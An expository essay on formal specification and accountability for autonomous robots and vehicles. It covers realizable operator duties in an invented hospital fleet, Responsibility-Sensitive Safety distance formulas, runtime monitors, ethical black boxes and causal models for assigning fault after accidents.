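A duty is realizable if some strategy fulfils it under every permitted sequence of events in the surroundings. A strategy is a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far. *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (2021) gives this definition, which is the usual one. If no such strategy exists, events in the surroundings can always prevent the duty from being fulfilled, whatever anyone does.

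Engineers treat this as a game between the operator and the robots, in which the robots can ask for help at the worst moments the contract allows. Suppose each answer takes exactly two minutes. If robots 4 and 7 ask at the same moment, the operator resolves one request after two minutes and the other after four, a minute past the three-minute limit. Switching between them doesn't help, because the two answers take four minutes of work and both are due in three. The three-minute duty is therefore not realizable.

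The robots win by making two requests at once, which is called a counter-strategy. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) describes how software can compute a counter-strategy and use it to suggest missing assumptions. A counter-strategy is useful because a manager can understand it without knowing any logic. Software can also look for an unrealizable core, a part of the specification that can't be fulfilled even on its own. Here the core consists of the duties to any two robots. The operator could fulfil either duty alone, so a manager who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

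Such mistakes are common. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann note in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) that first specifications are often unrealizable, and that incomplete assumptions are a frequent cause. A software engineer can fix this in an afternoon, but the same mistake in a job description can last for years because operators who miss the limit just seem slow.

### Three repairs

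*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes repairing an unrealizable specification by requiring less of the system or assuming more about its surroundings. Tumova and colleagues add a third option, changing the system itself. For the hospital, these repairs mean allowing a longer wait, assuming a limit on simultaneous requests, or adding operators.

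A four-minute limit would cover two simultaneous requests but not three. A power cut that stops all the lifts could make all 12 robots ask at once, and one operator would then need 24 minutes to resolve all the requests. More operators shorten the time, but not as fast as one might expect:

| Time limit | Operators needed if all 12 robots may ask at once |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 12 |
| 4 minutes | 6 |
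| 6 minutes | 4 |
| 12 minutes | 2 |
| 24 minutes | 1 |

The three-minute limit requires so many operators because each can finish only one two-minute answer within it. Extending the limit to four minutes would halve the staff needed, since each operator could finish two. Before hiring anyone, the hospital should therefore work out where a robot can safely wait for four minutes, or for 24. The limit could be longer for a robot beside a linen cupboard, which can wait all morning, than for one outside an operating theatre.

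The remaining repair restricts when robots may ask. Chatterjee and colleagues look for an assumption that constrains only the surroundings and is as weak as possible. For the three-minute duty, this means a robot asks only when the operator has at most one minute of work left on earlier requests. Allowing only one open request at a time would also make the duty realizable, but it would excuse operators from some requests they could have answered in time.

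A robot can't control when a lift door jams. The maker could program the robots to hold back their requests until the operator is nearly free. The operator would then meet every limit, but the robots would stand in the corridors as long as before. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) recommends assumptions that the surroundings can ensure. The hospital's robots can ensure this one only if they have something safe to do instead of asking, such as returning to the charger, or if the hospital sends out fewer of them.

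The game also does not account for how often a bad case occurs. Suppose, as before, that each robot works for 28 minutes on average, with random variation, but that every answer takes exactly two minutes. One operator with 12 robots would then miss the three-minute limit on about 58% of requests. Dividing the robots between two operators would reduce this to about 21%. The realizability check rejects both arrangements, although the second is clearly better.

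A sensible contract sets the operator a deadline that depends on the queue, and counts the requests the deadline doesn't cover. The operator must resolve a request within three minutes if at most one minute of work was ahead of it when it arrived, and must take the others in order. This duty is realizable. The managers decide how many robots each operator serves, so they are responsible for how many requests the deadline doesn't cover. If that is 58%, the operator hasn't failed at anything, and the figure is an exact measure of the hospital's understaffing.

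### Ought implies can, before anyone is hurt

Philosophers have long held that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. This principle is hard to apply fairly after an accident, because the investigator knows which robot mattered and it seems obvious that the operator could have dealt with that one first. The realizability check applies the principle before deployment, when nobody knows which robot will matter, and covers every sequence of requests the contract allows. A hospital can use the check to test whether duties are achievable, as Porter and colleagues demand, either by hand or, if the contract has more clauses, with software.

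If no strategy exists, no operator could have fulfilled the duty in all the permitted circumstances, however skilled or alert. Even if one exists, a human may be unable to follow it, because a strategy in the mathematical sense can depend on everything that has happened since the shift began and does not account for fatigue. The model may also be too optimistic about response times. If an answer can take up to four minutes, an operator cannot always meet the three-minute duty, even with a single robot. A realizable duty therefore still needs the replay tests described earlier, with real operators in the seventh hour of their shift.

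A realizable duty can still be foolish. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), which is about software that supervises robots, separates whether a specification expresses its author's intention from whether it is achievable. The hospital can check its intention using the scenarios from its semi-formal document. It writes down a dozen short runs, asks operators and nurses which ones are breaches, and compares their answers with the results of checking the runs against the formulas. A run in which nobody ever answers the robot would have exposed the mistake about "until" in a few minutes.

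### What a machine can prove about a robot

The hospital also wants to know whether the robot it has bought will do what the contract requires. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* that testing and simulation alone are not enough to show that a robot works correctly when it relies heavily on software to make decisions, particularly where safety is at stake.

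In model checking, a program explores every state that a model of the robot can reach and looks for a run that breaks the formula. If a programmer had added a rule that makes the robot try its route again after waiting ten minutes, a tester who always answered within five minutes would never see the rule take effect. A model checker would find the run in which no answer comes and the robot drives off after ten minutes, and would print it for the programmer.

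The model is a simplified description of the software, which may behave differently. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a checker that avoids this problem by exploring the possible executions of the actual program, and applies it to a software agent that serves as a ground robot's safety component. Checking a small component with the authority to stop the robot is more realistic than checking everything the robot runs. The hospital could ask the robot's maker for a small, checked program that keeps the robot still after a request, even if the rest of the software commands it to move.

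Other recent work extends checking to systems like the hospital's. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) models a group of robots running ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework, in a language that includes time. *AS2FM* (2025) applies statistical model checking, which samples many runs to estimate how often a property holds, rather than proving that it always does. Such an estimate is more informative than a proof for a response time that depends on how often robots get stuck. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) connects these checks to the safety case, so the engineer's proof becomes part of the documents an inspector reads.

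Synthesis reverses the process by having software construct behaviour that satisfies the specification. For one common class of formulas, *INPROVF* (2025) explains that the software turns the specification into a game between the robot and its surroundings, works out the states from which the robot is certain to win, and extracts a strategy from them. The second step is the realizability check, so a maker that uses synthesis discovers an impossible duty automatically. *INPROVF* uses large language models to help repair the robot's controller when the surroundings violate an assumption while the robot is working and its strategy no longer guarantees anything.

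One of the most useful results for a deployer is a method by Tumova and colleagues that calculates the strongest disturbance under which an underwater vehicle can still fulfil its specification. Engineers rarely know how strong the currents will be. If they overestimate them, no plan is possible, and if they underestimate them, they may lose the vehicle. With the calculated limit, the crew can compare it with the conditions at sea and decide whether to launch. A hospital could similarly calculate the heaviest load of requests under which its operators can fulfil their specification, and park some robots when requests exceed that load.

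All these methods need a lot of computation as systems grow. The usual translation turns a formula into a machine that a computer can search. That machine may grow exponentially with the formula's length, though Tumova and colleagues say that in practice it is usually much smaller. For signal temporal logic, which deals with continuous quantities such as speed and distance, no general procedure can always decide whether a system satisfies a formula. These methods can easily handle two clauses and 12 robots, but not a complete account of a hospital morning.

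### Where the proof stops

On the day of the bruised foot, the hospital could have had a perfect proof of the clause "if there is an obstacle ahead, the robot stops." The robot satisfied that clause because its software had *obstacle* set to false throughout.

The usefulness of a formula depends on how well its terms match the world, and in many robots that match is learned. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, give the example of a system that puts the probability of a pedestrian in a video frame at 83%. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it puts the probability at 26% and rates a road sign as more likely. Machine learning is attractive because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like. Burton and colleagues point out that the problem of specification remains, because engineers must still show that what the system learned matches what people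 meant.

They use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they write in its specification. The gap has three causes, all present in the hospital. Corridors are too varied and changeable to describe completely. The robot is complicated and changes with each update. It has also taken over decisions that porters used to make without needing instructions, such as waiting while a patient with a drip stand gets through a door.

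Designers can narrow the gap by confining the machine to places they know well, limiting what the learned parts may decide, or adding sensors of a different type as a cross-check, but these measures have drawbacks. Burton and colleagues observe that confinement makes the machine less useful and extra sensors make it more expensive. The hospital faced the same kind of trade-off when the maker advised it to keep the robots away from wheelchairs, because doing so delayed the linen.

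Models of people are another weak point. The worker in the warehouse simulation walks at 0.5 to 0.85 metres a second, either straight across the route or at an angle of about 20 degrees towards the robot. A proof based on that description would not cover a worker who stopped to answer a phone. The two-minute answer in the hospital's contract is also a crude model of a person.

Rules written for people are often too loose to formalise. Sogokon and colleagues describe an attempt by Webster and others to check an uncrewed aircraft against Britain's Rules of the Air, a document of some 15,000 words. Webster's group formalised three short passages, including the rule that two aircraft approaching head-on must both turn right. Requirements that refer to a human pilot's skill cannot yet be formalised. Similarly, the operator's response times and permitted commands can be written as formulas, but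 "takes reasonable care" has to stay in English for people to judge. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is an attempt to define even reasonable care exactly, though only for driving.

Language models can now translate a manager's English into temporal logic. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that if the translation is wrong, the planner will pursue the wrong task. The error may go unnoticed, because the manager probably can't read the formula and the engineer who can read it may not know what the manager meant.

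### Who answers for the specification

No proof can reveal a requirement that nobody wrote. Ghanem (2026) makes this argument about software security in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. Every automatic check compares a program with a stated property, so the check will pass if the property itself permits the harm or omits the case. Only the owner of the requirement, the person or organisation the system is for, can then settle whether the requirement was wrong. Ghanem gives owners this role because they are entitled to decide what the system ought to do, not because they are infallible.

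This is right about the purpose of a system. If linen arrives at ten, only the hospital can say whether it wanted linen by nine. It is less convincing about harm to others. The hospital owns the rule that let robots into a corridor with wheelchairs, but it has no special authority to decide whether that rule was acceptable to the patients in them. A patient, an inspector or a court can judge the requirement wrong even if the hospital is satisfied. It is better to describe the owner as the one who has to answer for the requirement, since others may judge it too.

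*AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (Basir, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, defining a system as responsible if and only if it can never reach a forbidden state. This is a demanding definition of safety, but it also leaves open who must answer for the system. Someone must decide which states to forbid. If a hospital forbade every state in which a robot touches a patient, it could comply only by having no robots.

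A formal specification therefore moves responsibility towards the people who write and approve it. If the operator's written duty is only "the safe running of the fleet", a late answer looks like the operator's lapse. With a contract, someone chose three minutes, someone estimated that an answer takes two, and someone approved 12 robots after seeing the case in which two of them ask at once. Those people had more time to think and more power to decide otherwise than the operator did. The operator is still responsible for the remaining clauses, such as taking requests in order, and a runtime monitor can compare those with what happened on the shift.

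A contract can also be written to shift responsibility onto others. The maker of the hospital's robots could add the assumption that no object in the corridors is lower than 20 centimetres. Every proof about the robots would then be valid, but if a robot bruised a wheelchair user's foot, the contract would put the hospital at fault. Whoever approves a contract should therefore examine the assumptions more suspiciously than the guarantees, and refuse any that nobody in the building can keep. The logistics manager should not sign for the operators, who know best whether they can answer within two minutes.

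## Fixing in advance what counts as fault on the road

The people who run a hospital's robots can agree on a contract before an accident, but road users are strangers who have no chance to do so, and they argue afterwards about what each should have done. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an attempt to settle that argument in advance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

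Mobileye wanted a formal rule partly because test driving can't provide enough evidence that a car is safe. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, its maker would have to drive it for some 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the software. No car can avoid every accident either, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it. Mobileye therefore aims for a car that never causes an accident.

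### Five rules and a proper response

RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. A car must not run into the one in front of it.
2. It must not pull recklessly into another car's path.
3. It may accept right of way from others but must not seize it.
4. It must take extra care where its view is restricted.
5. It must prevent any accident that it can prevent without bringing about a different one.

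By the third rule, for example, a green light doesn't entitle a driver to hit a car that is stuck in the junction.

Two cars are in a dangerous situation when they are too close both lengthways and sideways. Each must then make a "proper response", which depends on the distance that became unsafe last. If one car was following another and got too close, the following car must brake, and the car in front must not brake harder than a fixed maximum. If the cars were side by side and one moved towards the other, that car must stop moving sideways. A car that fails to respond properly is responsible for the resulting crash.

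The order of events matters because different crashes can look the same at the moment of impact. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer, in *From Safety to Guilty & from Liveness to Niceness*, compare a driver who falls asleep and runs into the car ahead with a driver who hits a car that has just cut in. RSS distinguishes the two crashes by which distance became unsafe last. In the second case it was the sideways distance, so the car that cut in is at fault.

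Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users respond properly, no collisions occur. A crash can only follow a dangerous situation, and the cars were safe just before that situation began. If they respond properly from the moment it begins, they return to a safe distance or stop without colliding. Each car can work out its response to every other car separately and follow the strictest, because the required responses never conflict. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm the part about one car following another. But the result holds only if everyone complies, including human drivers, and if the assumptions behind the safe distances are true.

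### The safe following distance

To find the safe distance, imagine the worst case that the rules allow. The front car, travelling at v_f, brakes as hard as anyone may assume, at b_max. It stops after v_f²/(2·b_max) metres. The rear car, travelling at v_r, takes ρ seconds to respond, and in the worst case is accelerating at a during that time. It covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² metres and reaches a speed of v_r + ρ·a. It then brakes at b_min, the least braking that the rules demand of it, and needs another (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) metres. The gap has to make up the difference:

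safe distance = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. With both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s², the figures are:

| | ρ = 0.5 s | ρ = 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel before braking | 10.3 m | 32.3 m |
| Rear car's travel while braking | 55.1 m | 66.1 m |
| Front car's stopping distance | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
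| Safe distance | 40.4 m | 73.4 m |

The extra second adds 33 metres. Only 20 of these come from travelling at the original speed for longer, and the other 13 come from the assumption that the car accelerates until it responds.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can give a safe distance too short to prevent a crash. It compares where the two cars come to rest, which is enough if the front car brakes harder, as the original proof assumes. Suppose a car with good brakes (8 m/s²) follows a lorry with poor ones (4 m/s²), both at 20 m/s, with a response time of half a second. The formula gives a safe distance of zero because the car would stop well short of where the lorry does. But the car closes in by almost two metres before its better brakes take effect, so it hits the lorry unless the gap is at least that long. Koopman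 and colleagues add a term to the formula for such cases.

### Who bears the risk

The choice of numbers determines who is at fault. Suppose a regulator decided that drivers could assume nobody brakes harder than 6 m/s² instead of 8. With a response time of half a second, the required gap would fall from 40 metres to 32. If the driver in front then braked at 8 to avoid a child, a car following at 32 metres could hit them at 29 km/h despite braking as the rules require. The driver in front would be responsible for having braked too hard. Under the original figure, the following car would be responsible for having driven too close. (In both cases the fifth rule would require it to brake harder or swerve if it safely could.)

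Programming a car to assume that the one ahead could brake harder protects the driver in front, but it spreads the cars out and slows traffic. A car that had to allow for the one ahead stopping instantly would need a gap of 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set the assumed braking values. That is sensible, because a maker gains from shorter gaps while strangers bear much of the risk.

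So far, companies have done much of this work themselves. In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published a standard, IEEE 2846, that lists the minimum assumptions developers must consider, for a set of scenarios, about what other road users may reasonably do. IEEE (2026) reports an amendment that adds scenarios and types of road user. All eight voting members of the group responsible are companies, including Waymo, Aurora, Zoox and Nvidia, and regulators attend only occasionally, as observers. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, describes ways to find values for the assumptions. IEEE's working group says neither document guarantees a system's overall safety.

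Traffic law rarely supplies the numbers either. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks driving decisions proposed by a language model, uses a German rule that drivers must generally keep far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. To turn this rule into a formula, someone has to specify how hard each vehicle can brake and decide how to interpret the word "generally".

Researchers are nevertheless translating a good deal of traffic law into formal rules. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes temporal-logic versions of German rules and the Vienna Convention, as well as a machine-readable Highway Code. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates traffic rules into the logic programming language Prolog. Some formal versions also measure by what margin a vehicle satisfies a rule. *Auditable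 and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) uses such measures but lets vehicles pursue their own goals once they meet the legal minimum. This resembles how people drive, but it makes the choice of minimum more important.

### Duties that nobody intended

A rule can have consequences its authors never noticed. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, looked for such consequences by translating the plain-language rules into a logic of obligation. Temporal logic alone is unsuitable because whatever is always true is true now, so reading "always" as "obligatory" would mean that nobody ever breaks a duty. Their logic distinguishes what a car will do, what it can do, what it ensures and what it ought to ensure. A car ought to ensure something if all its best available actions guarantee it.

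Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left out the fourth and fifth rules as too vague, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give technical definitions for both. The third rule caused trouble because one natural version says that a car must either stay out of the junction or have everyone's permission to enter. If the car skids on a wet road and can't stay out, it is then obliged to make everyone else give way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replace this with the rule that a car without right of way does not proceed. They add a duty on the whole group to let somebody go, since otherwise traffic would stand still. However, "if you don't have right of way, don't proceed" is logically equivalent to "have right of way or don't proceed", so the skidding car seems to end up with much the same odd duty.

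Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's most serious finding is that RSS allows a car to facilitate accidents between other cars. RSS requires a car to consider only collisions that would involve it. But a car that keeps braking for no reason may make the car behind it brake too, so that a third car runs into the second. They reach their conclusion using a logic in which refraining from refraining from something is the same as doing it. The conclusion is slightly harsh, because the operator they use applies only when a car's action guarantees the accident, and needless braking rarely does.

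Still, RSS does have this gap, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves describe an example. A car swerves at the last moment around a stationary car. The driver behind couldn't see the stationary car and hits it. That driver was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping its distance from whatever was in front of it. The car that swerved broke the rules but wasn't involved in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody is clearly responsible.

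Small differences in wording can also change what counts as fault. In the RSS paper, a car changing lanes need not wait for a perfect gap. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) formalises this as an obligation not to insist on waiting. The later version of their work makes it a permission, so a cautious car does nothing wrong.

### When a safety proof fails

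Mitsch and colleagues, who use theorem provers to check robots, find that failed proofs are often informative. A proof usually fails because there are circumstances in which the robot can't stay safe whatever it does. By examining these circumstances, engineers learn what they must assume about everyone else's behaviour and can then ask whose action made the situation unsafe. They have to change the robot if its own action did, but if someone else's did, they can add an assumption that reasonable people don't behave that way.

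That second option is convenient for the engineers, who can make almost any proof succeed by assuming enough, but the assumption has to be fair to the people it describes. Under one simple norm, a robot must stop to avoid a collision, and whoever was still moving is to blame. As Mitsch and colleagues point out, this norm would excuse a robot that stopped in front of a train.

Such norms are easier to write for roads because lanes and signs show who should be where. For open space, Mitsch and colleagues consider blaming a robot for hitting anything that was in its area of responsibility (such as the space ahead of it) when it began a manoeuvre. Two robots that both turn suddenly can collide without either having been in the other's area, so neither would be at fault under this rule. A hospital corridor is more like open space than a motorway, so the hospital would have to decide where robots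 keep to one side and who gives way at doors.

### Wrong measurements and disobedient pedestrians

A car can follow every rule and still crash because its measurements are wrong. If the sensors in the example with a gap of 40 metres overestimate the front car's speed by 2 m/s, the true safe distance is 45 metres. The car is then five metres too close, but its own calculations don't show this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose at least two independent sensing systems for every object, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the subject, cites a variant that allows for uncertain perception. IEEE 2846 does not cover perception errors.

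Road conditions can be just as uncertain. If ice reduces the rear car's braking to 1 m/s² while the front car can still brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance grows from 40 metres to 206. A car that always allowed for this would keep too far back to be useful on dry roads. Koopman and colleagues therefore divide driving conditions into narrow categories, each with its own proof. The car may still pick the wrong category, and the proof for dry roads doesn't apply if it has failed to notice ice.

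For pedestrians, RSS uses the same ideas with different numbers. Someone standing in a residential street has priority, and a car must be able to stop at least 50 centimetres away from them. This distance allows for the person accelerating at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slowing at the same rate. The invented hospital's robot would not have bruised the patient's foot if it had kept that distance, but it would have needed to detect the foot to do so.

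Under RSS, a car must brake for a pedestrian who crosses against a red light if it has room to stop. If it doesn't have room and hits the pedestrian, it isn't responsible. A car may also assume that nobody will dart out from behind a parked vehicle. These rules are defensible for adults. But RSS only determines who broke a rule, so it would hold a five-year-old who runs into the road responsible, although few people would blame a child of that age.

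Even the published numbers need checking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that a car may enter the path of someone running down a residential street at 10 km/h only if it is at least about 15 metres ahead. But with the parameters they give, the runner could stop in about five metres. If a car pulled out ten metres ahead and the runner collided with it, the car would be responsible under the published figure, but the runner would be responsible under the distance calculated from the parameters.

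### Advice from a remote assistant

The RSS rules apply to road users and don't mention anyone who advises a car from a control room. If a car fails to respond properly, the car is responsible under RSS, but the deployer, the maker and the assistant still have to work out which of them is responsible.

Fault depends partly on what kind of advice the assistant gave. If the assistant suggests a route and the car checks every distance itself, bad advice should only waste time. Telling the car what is on the road, such as that the object ahead is an empty bag, is more dangerous. If the assistant is wrong and the car accepts the claim, it will respond correctly to false information. The assistant is then answerable for the mistake, but so is whoever let one person's word override the sensors.

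Advice can also lead a car to break the law while still complying with RSS. The Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after receiving wrong advice may have kept a safe distance from every road user it could detect. Unless someone had programmed in the special priority that the law gives children near a school bus, the car might not have been at fault under RSS.

When a remote employee steers the car, the signal delay becomes part of the response time. For two cars at 10 miles per hour, the limit for Tesla's remote drivers, the safe distance is about 15 metres with a response time of 1.5 seconds and the same acceleration and braking figures as before. If the picture takes a quarter of a second to reach the driver and the command takes as long to reach the car, the safe distance rises to about 21 metres. A deployer that kept the 15-metre setting would make its remote drivers follow too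 closely, and they could not correct this by paying more attention.

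## Recording events and working out who contributed to an accident

Rules about safe distances, response times and an operator's duties can settle who was at fault only if somebody can find out afterwards what the distances and times were and whether the operator carried out their duties.

Suppose the invented hospital has a second accident. At 10:00:00, robot 4 asks for help because a trolley blocks its corridor. At 10:00:30, robot 7 stops on a ramp, detects that its brake is slipping and sends a request that its software marks as urgent. The operator is busy with another robot until 10:01:00, then takes the two requests in order of arrival, freeing robot 4 by 10:03:00 before turning to robot 7. At 10:04:00, while the operator is still working on robot 7, its brake gives way and it rolls down the ramp into a patient. The operator, the maker and whoever last serviced the brake may all have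 contributed.

### What a trace must hold

A trace is the recorded sequence of events and states in one run of a system. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, write about software agents that can call each other, or people, to account. They want a trace to contain the relevant state of the world at each decision, the options and the reasons for choosing among them, and the results. For a fleet with an operator, that means at least five kinds of entry:

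| Entry | Example from the ramp accident | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot sensed | Slope, brake pressure, wheel movement | Whether the brake was slipping before 10:00:30 |
| What the operator was shown, and when | Robot 7's request, its colour and its place on the screen | Whether the operator could tell that it was urgent |
| What was asked and answered | Each request and command, with the times of sending and receipt | Whether a command came late or got lost |
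| Other open requests | Robot 4, and the robot before it | What else needed the operator's attention |
| Software version | The versions on each robot and on the console | Whether an update had changed the robot's behaviour |

A robot can log when it sent a request, but not when the request appeared on the operator's screen. If the console displayed robot 7's request in the same grey as all the others, the operator could not have known that it was urgent. The hospital therefore has to record what the console displayed as well as what the robots did, and keep their clocks synchronized. If robot 7's clock were 40 seconds slow, a request it sent at 10:00:30 would be logged at 9:59:50, and the operator would appear to have ignored the robot that sent the first request.

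Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner (2016), in *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures*, add requirements for the record as a whole. Every entry must describe something that really happened, the record must include every relevant event, and it must be impossible to alter the record later. They also want a standard format, so that an investigator can combine the logs of different machines. It should be possible to add new kinds of entry, because no designer can list every relevant event in advance.

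Some relevant facts never reach a log, such as a drone pilot's reasons for flying. An investigator can learn these only by asking the pilot or other witnesses, and the pilot may lie. The hospital should ask the operator on the day of the accident why robot 4 came first, before anyone has had time to settle on a convenient version.

Recording everything causes problems too. Cranefield and Oren point out that the record of one task may expose people involved in another, and that the person who gives an account and the person who demands it may disagree about what is relevant. They doubt that any choice can be proved correct, and suggest that organisations set rules for it. A hospital might keep its request log for years but delete camera images of patients after a few weeks unless someone reports an incident.

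### The first broken clause

A runtime monitor compares a system's trace with its specification while the system runs. Runtime monitors are part of runtime verification, which Kacianka and Pretschner (2018) describe in *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* as a collection of techniques for checking whether a system violates a correctness property.

The monitor keeps a note for each clause and each robot. When robot 7 requests help, the monitor notes that the robot must stand still until the operator answers. If the answer arrives, the monitor deletes the note. If the wheels turn first, it reports a breach and the time it occurred. For a duty with a deadline, it also starts a clock. The monitor cannot detect breaches of some clauses, such as "every order is eventually delivered", because no finite record can show that an order will never arrive. The hospital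 has to add a time limit to that clause before a monitor can find a breach.

In the ramp accident, robot 7 was the first to break the contract proposed earlier. At 10:04:00 it moved before the operator had answered, which broke its guarantee to stand still until then. The operator broke no clause. The contract gives the operator three minutes to answer a request that arrives with at most one minute of work ahead of it, and requires the operator to take other requests in order. Robot 4's request had one minute of work ahead of it, and the operator answered it in exactly three minutes. Robot 7's request had two and a half minutes of work ahead of it, so no deadline applied.

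A committee that stopped there would hold the maker liable. But a technician may have skipped the brake inspection a week earlier, and the monitor can't detect that if no clause covers inspections. The first breach may also be unrelated to the accident. For example, if the operator had missed a deadline for robot 11 at 9:40, that would have been the first breach of the shift.

Conduct that breaks no clause can also contribute to an accident. If the operator had answered robot 7 first, the patient would probably have been safe. But robot 4 would have waited until 10:05:00, and the monitor would have reported the operator for missing robot 4's deadline. The contract was badly written because it penalised the better choice. A monitor can't detect such contributions because it examines only what happened, and finding a cause requires working out what would have happened otherwise.

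### Recorders for robots and vehicles

Aircraft have carried flight recorders for decades, and roboticists have proposed an equivalent for robots. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) credits the idea of an "ethical black box" to Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka. It would record all relevant data, including the internal states of any software that checks the robot's actions against ethical rules. What to record, how often, for how long and how to protect privacy were then open questions.

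*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes in more detail what an ethical black box would store, using the humanoid robot Pepper as its example. The box would record sensor readings, motor commands, the joints' actual positions and the AI's high-level decisions. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) offered a draft open standard for such a recorder in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, and intended it for near misses as well as accidents. Because the recorder's data come from the robot, a hospital that bought robots with an ethical black box would still need a separate record of the operator's console.

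IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard for autonomous systems, sets graded levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators. A hospital could name the level it wants in its purchase contract instead of specifying a particular device.

Road vehicles have stricter rules. On 24 June 2026, the vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to UN News (2026), vehicles must carry a data storage system that records safety-relevant data and makes them available for oversight. Manufacturers must also monitor and report how their vehicles perform after deployment. UN Regulations 160 and 169 already cover event data recorders, with Regulation 169 applying to heavy vehicles.

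Equipment suppliers want less data to be recorded. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), a statement by CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, warns that compulsory storage of non-essential data would raise costs and complicate vehicles. That may be true, but nobody can be sure before an accident which data are non-essential, and suppliers are among those the data might show to be at fault.

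Access to recorded data may matter as much as storing it. The UN's working group was still preparing guidance in May 2026 on what it means for data to be "readily accessible", according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that follows vehicle regulation.

The rules also focus on the moment of impact. A proposal on the same website, GlobalAutoRegs, would require camera images from the seven seconds before and after a triggering event. The working group agreed to make these images mandatory, though the forum amended the data-recording specifications again before adopting the regulation. Fourteen seconds of images may be enough to explain why a car braked late. In the ramp accident, they would show the robot rolling but not the operator's choice three minutes earlier. The regulation would not apply to a delivery robot in a hospital corridor anyway, because it covers only cars, buses, lorries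 and some light vehicles.

### The cleaning robot and the vase

Even a good record needs interpretation. Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner imagine that someone leaves a cleaning robot working in a room that is empty except for a vase, and returns an hour later to find the vase broken. The robot is the most obvious cause, but a cat may have come in through a window, or there may have been a small earthquake.

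The robot's log records its start at second 5 and bumps at seconds 35, 70 and 90. To interpret these, an investigator needs knowledge about the robot, which the paper calls a system model, and general knowledge about the world. The robot takes 30 seconds to cross the room and five to turn round. It should therefore hit a wall at seconds 35, 70 and 105. The bump at second 90 came only 15 seconds into the third crossing, so the robot hit something other than a wall.

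The cat may still have broken the vase by jumping into it, but if the windows were closed, the robot very probably did. A log of the robot's position every five seconds and of how hard each bump was would have helped, because a vase gives way more easily than a wall. The authors use "background" for everything that is in neither the log nor the models. They include it explicitly in the analysis to remind investigators that the true cause may lie there.

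Responsibility for the broken vase depends on what the maker promised, so the log can't settle it. If the instructions limited the robot to rooms without fragile objects, the person who started it should have moved the vase. If the maker sold it for rooms with vases in them, the maker should have given it a way to detect them. The paper's method is meant to produce a list of possible causes and suspects for a human to examine. The authors had not yet worked out how to extract causes automatically, but they planned to test the method on a modified cleaning robot, which they chose partly because it can stand in for service robots like the TUGs that Parkview uses.

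### Models of who could have changed the outcome

Kacianka and Pretschner (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, replace such diagrams with structural causal models. A model of this kind has two sets of variables. The external ones come from outside the model, which doesn't explain them. An equation determines each of the internal ones from the others. For the ramp accident, let *B* be 1 if robot 7's brake is worn, *A* be 1 if the operator takes the requests in order of arrival, and *H* be 1 if the robot hits the patient. Then

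*H* = *B* × *A*

Changing either *B* or *A* to 0 changes *H* to 0, so if the equation is right, both the worn brake and the order of the answers were causes. Someone who disagrees has to say which part of the equation is wrong.

Kacianka and Pretschner distinguish cause, responsibility and blame. A cause is a purely technical matter. An entity is responsible if it was committed to acting in a certain way, could affect the outcome, and would have prevented that outcome by acting normally. An observer assigns blame when events depart from their own idea of normal. Accountability also requires a person or organisation that somebody is entitled to question, and a model that shows the part they played.

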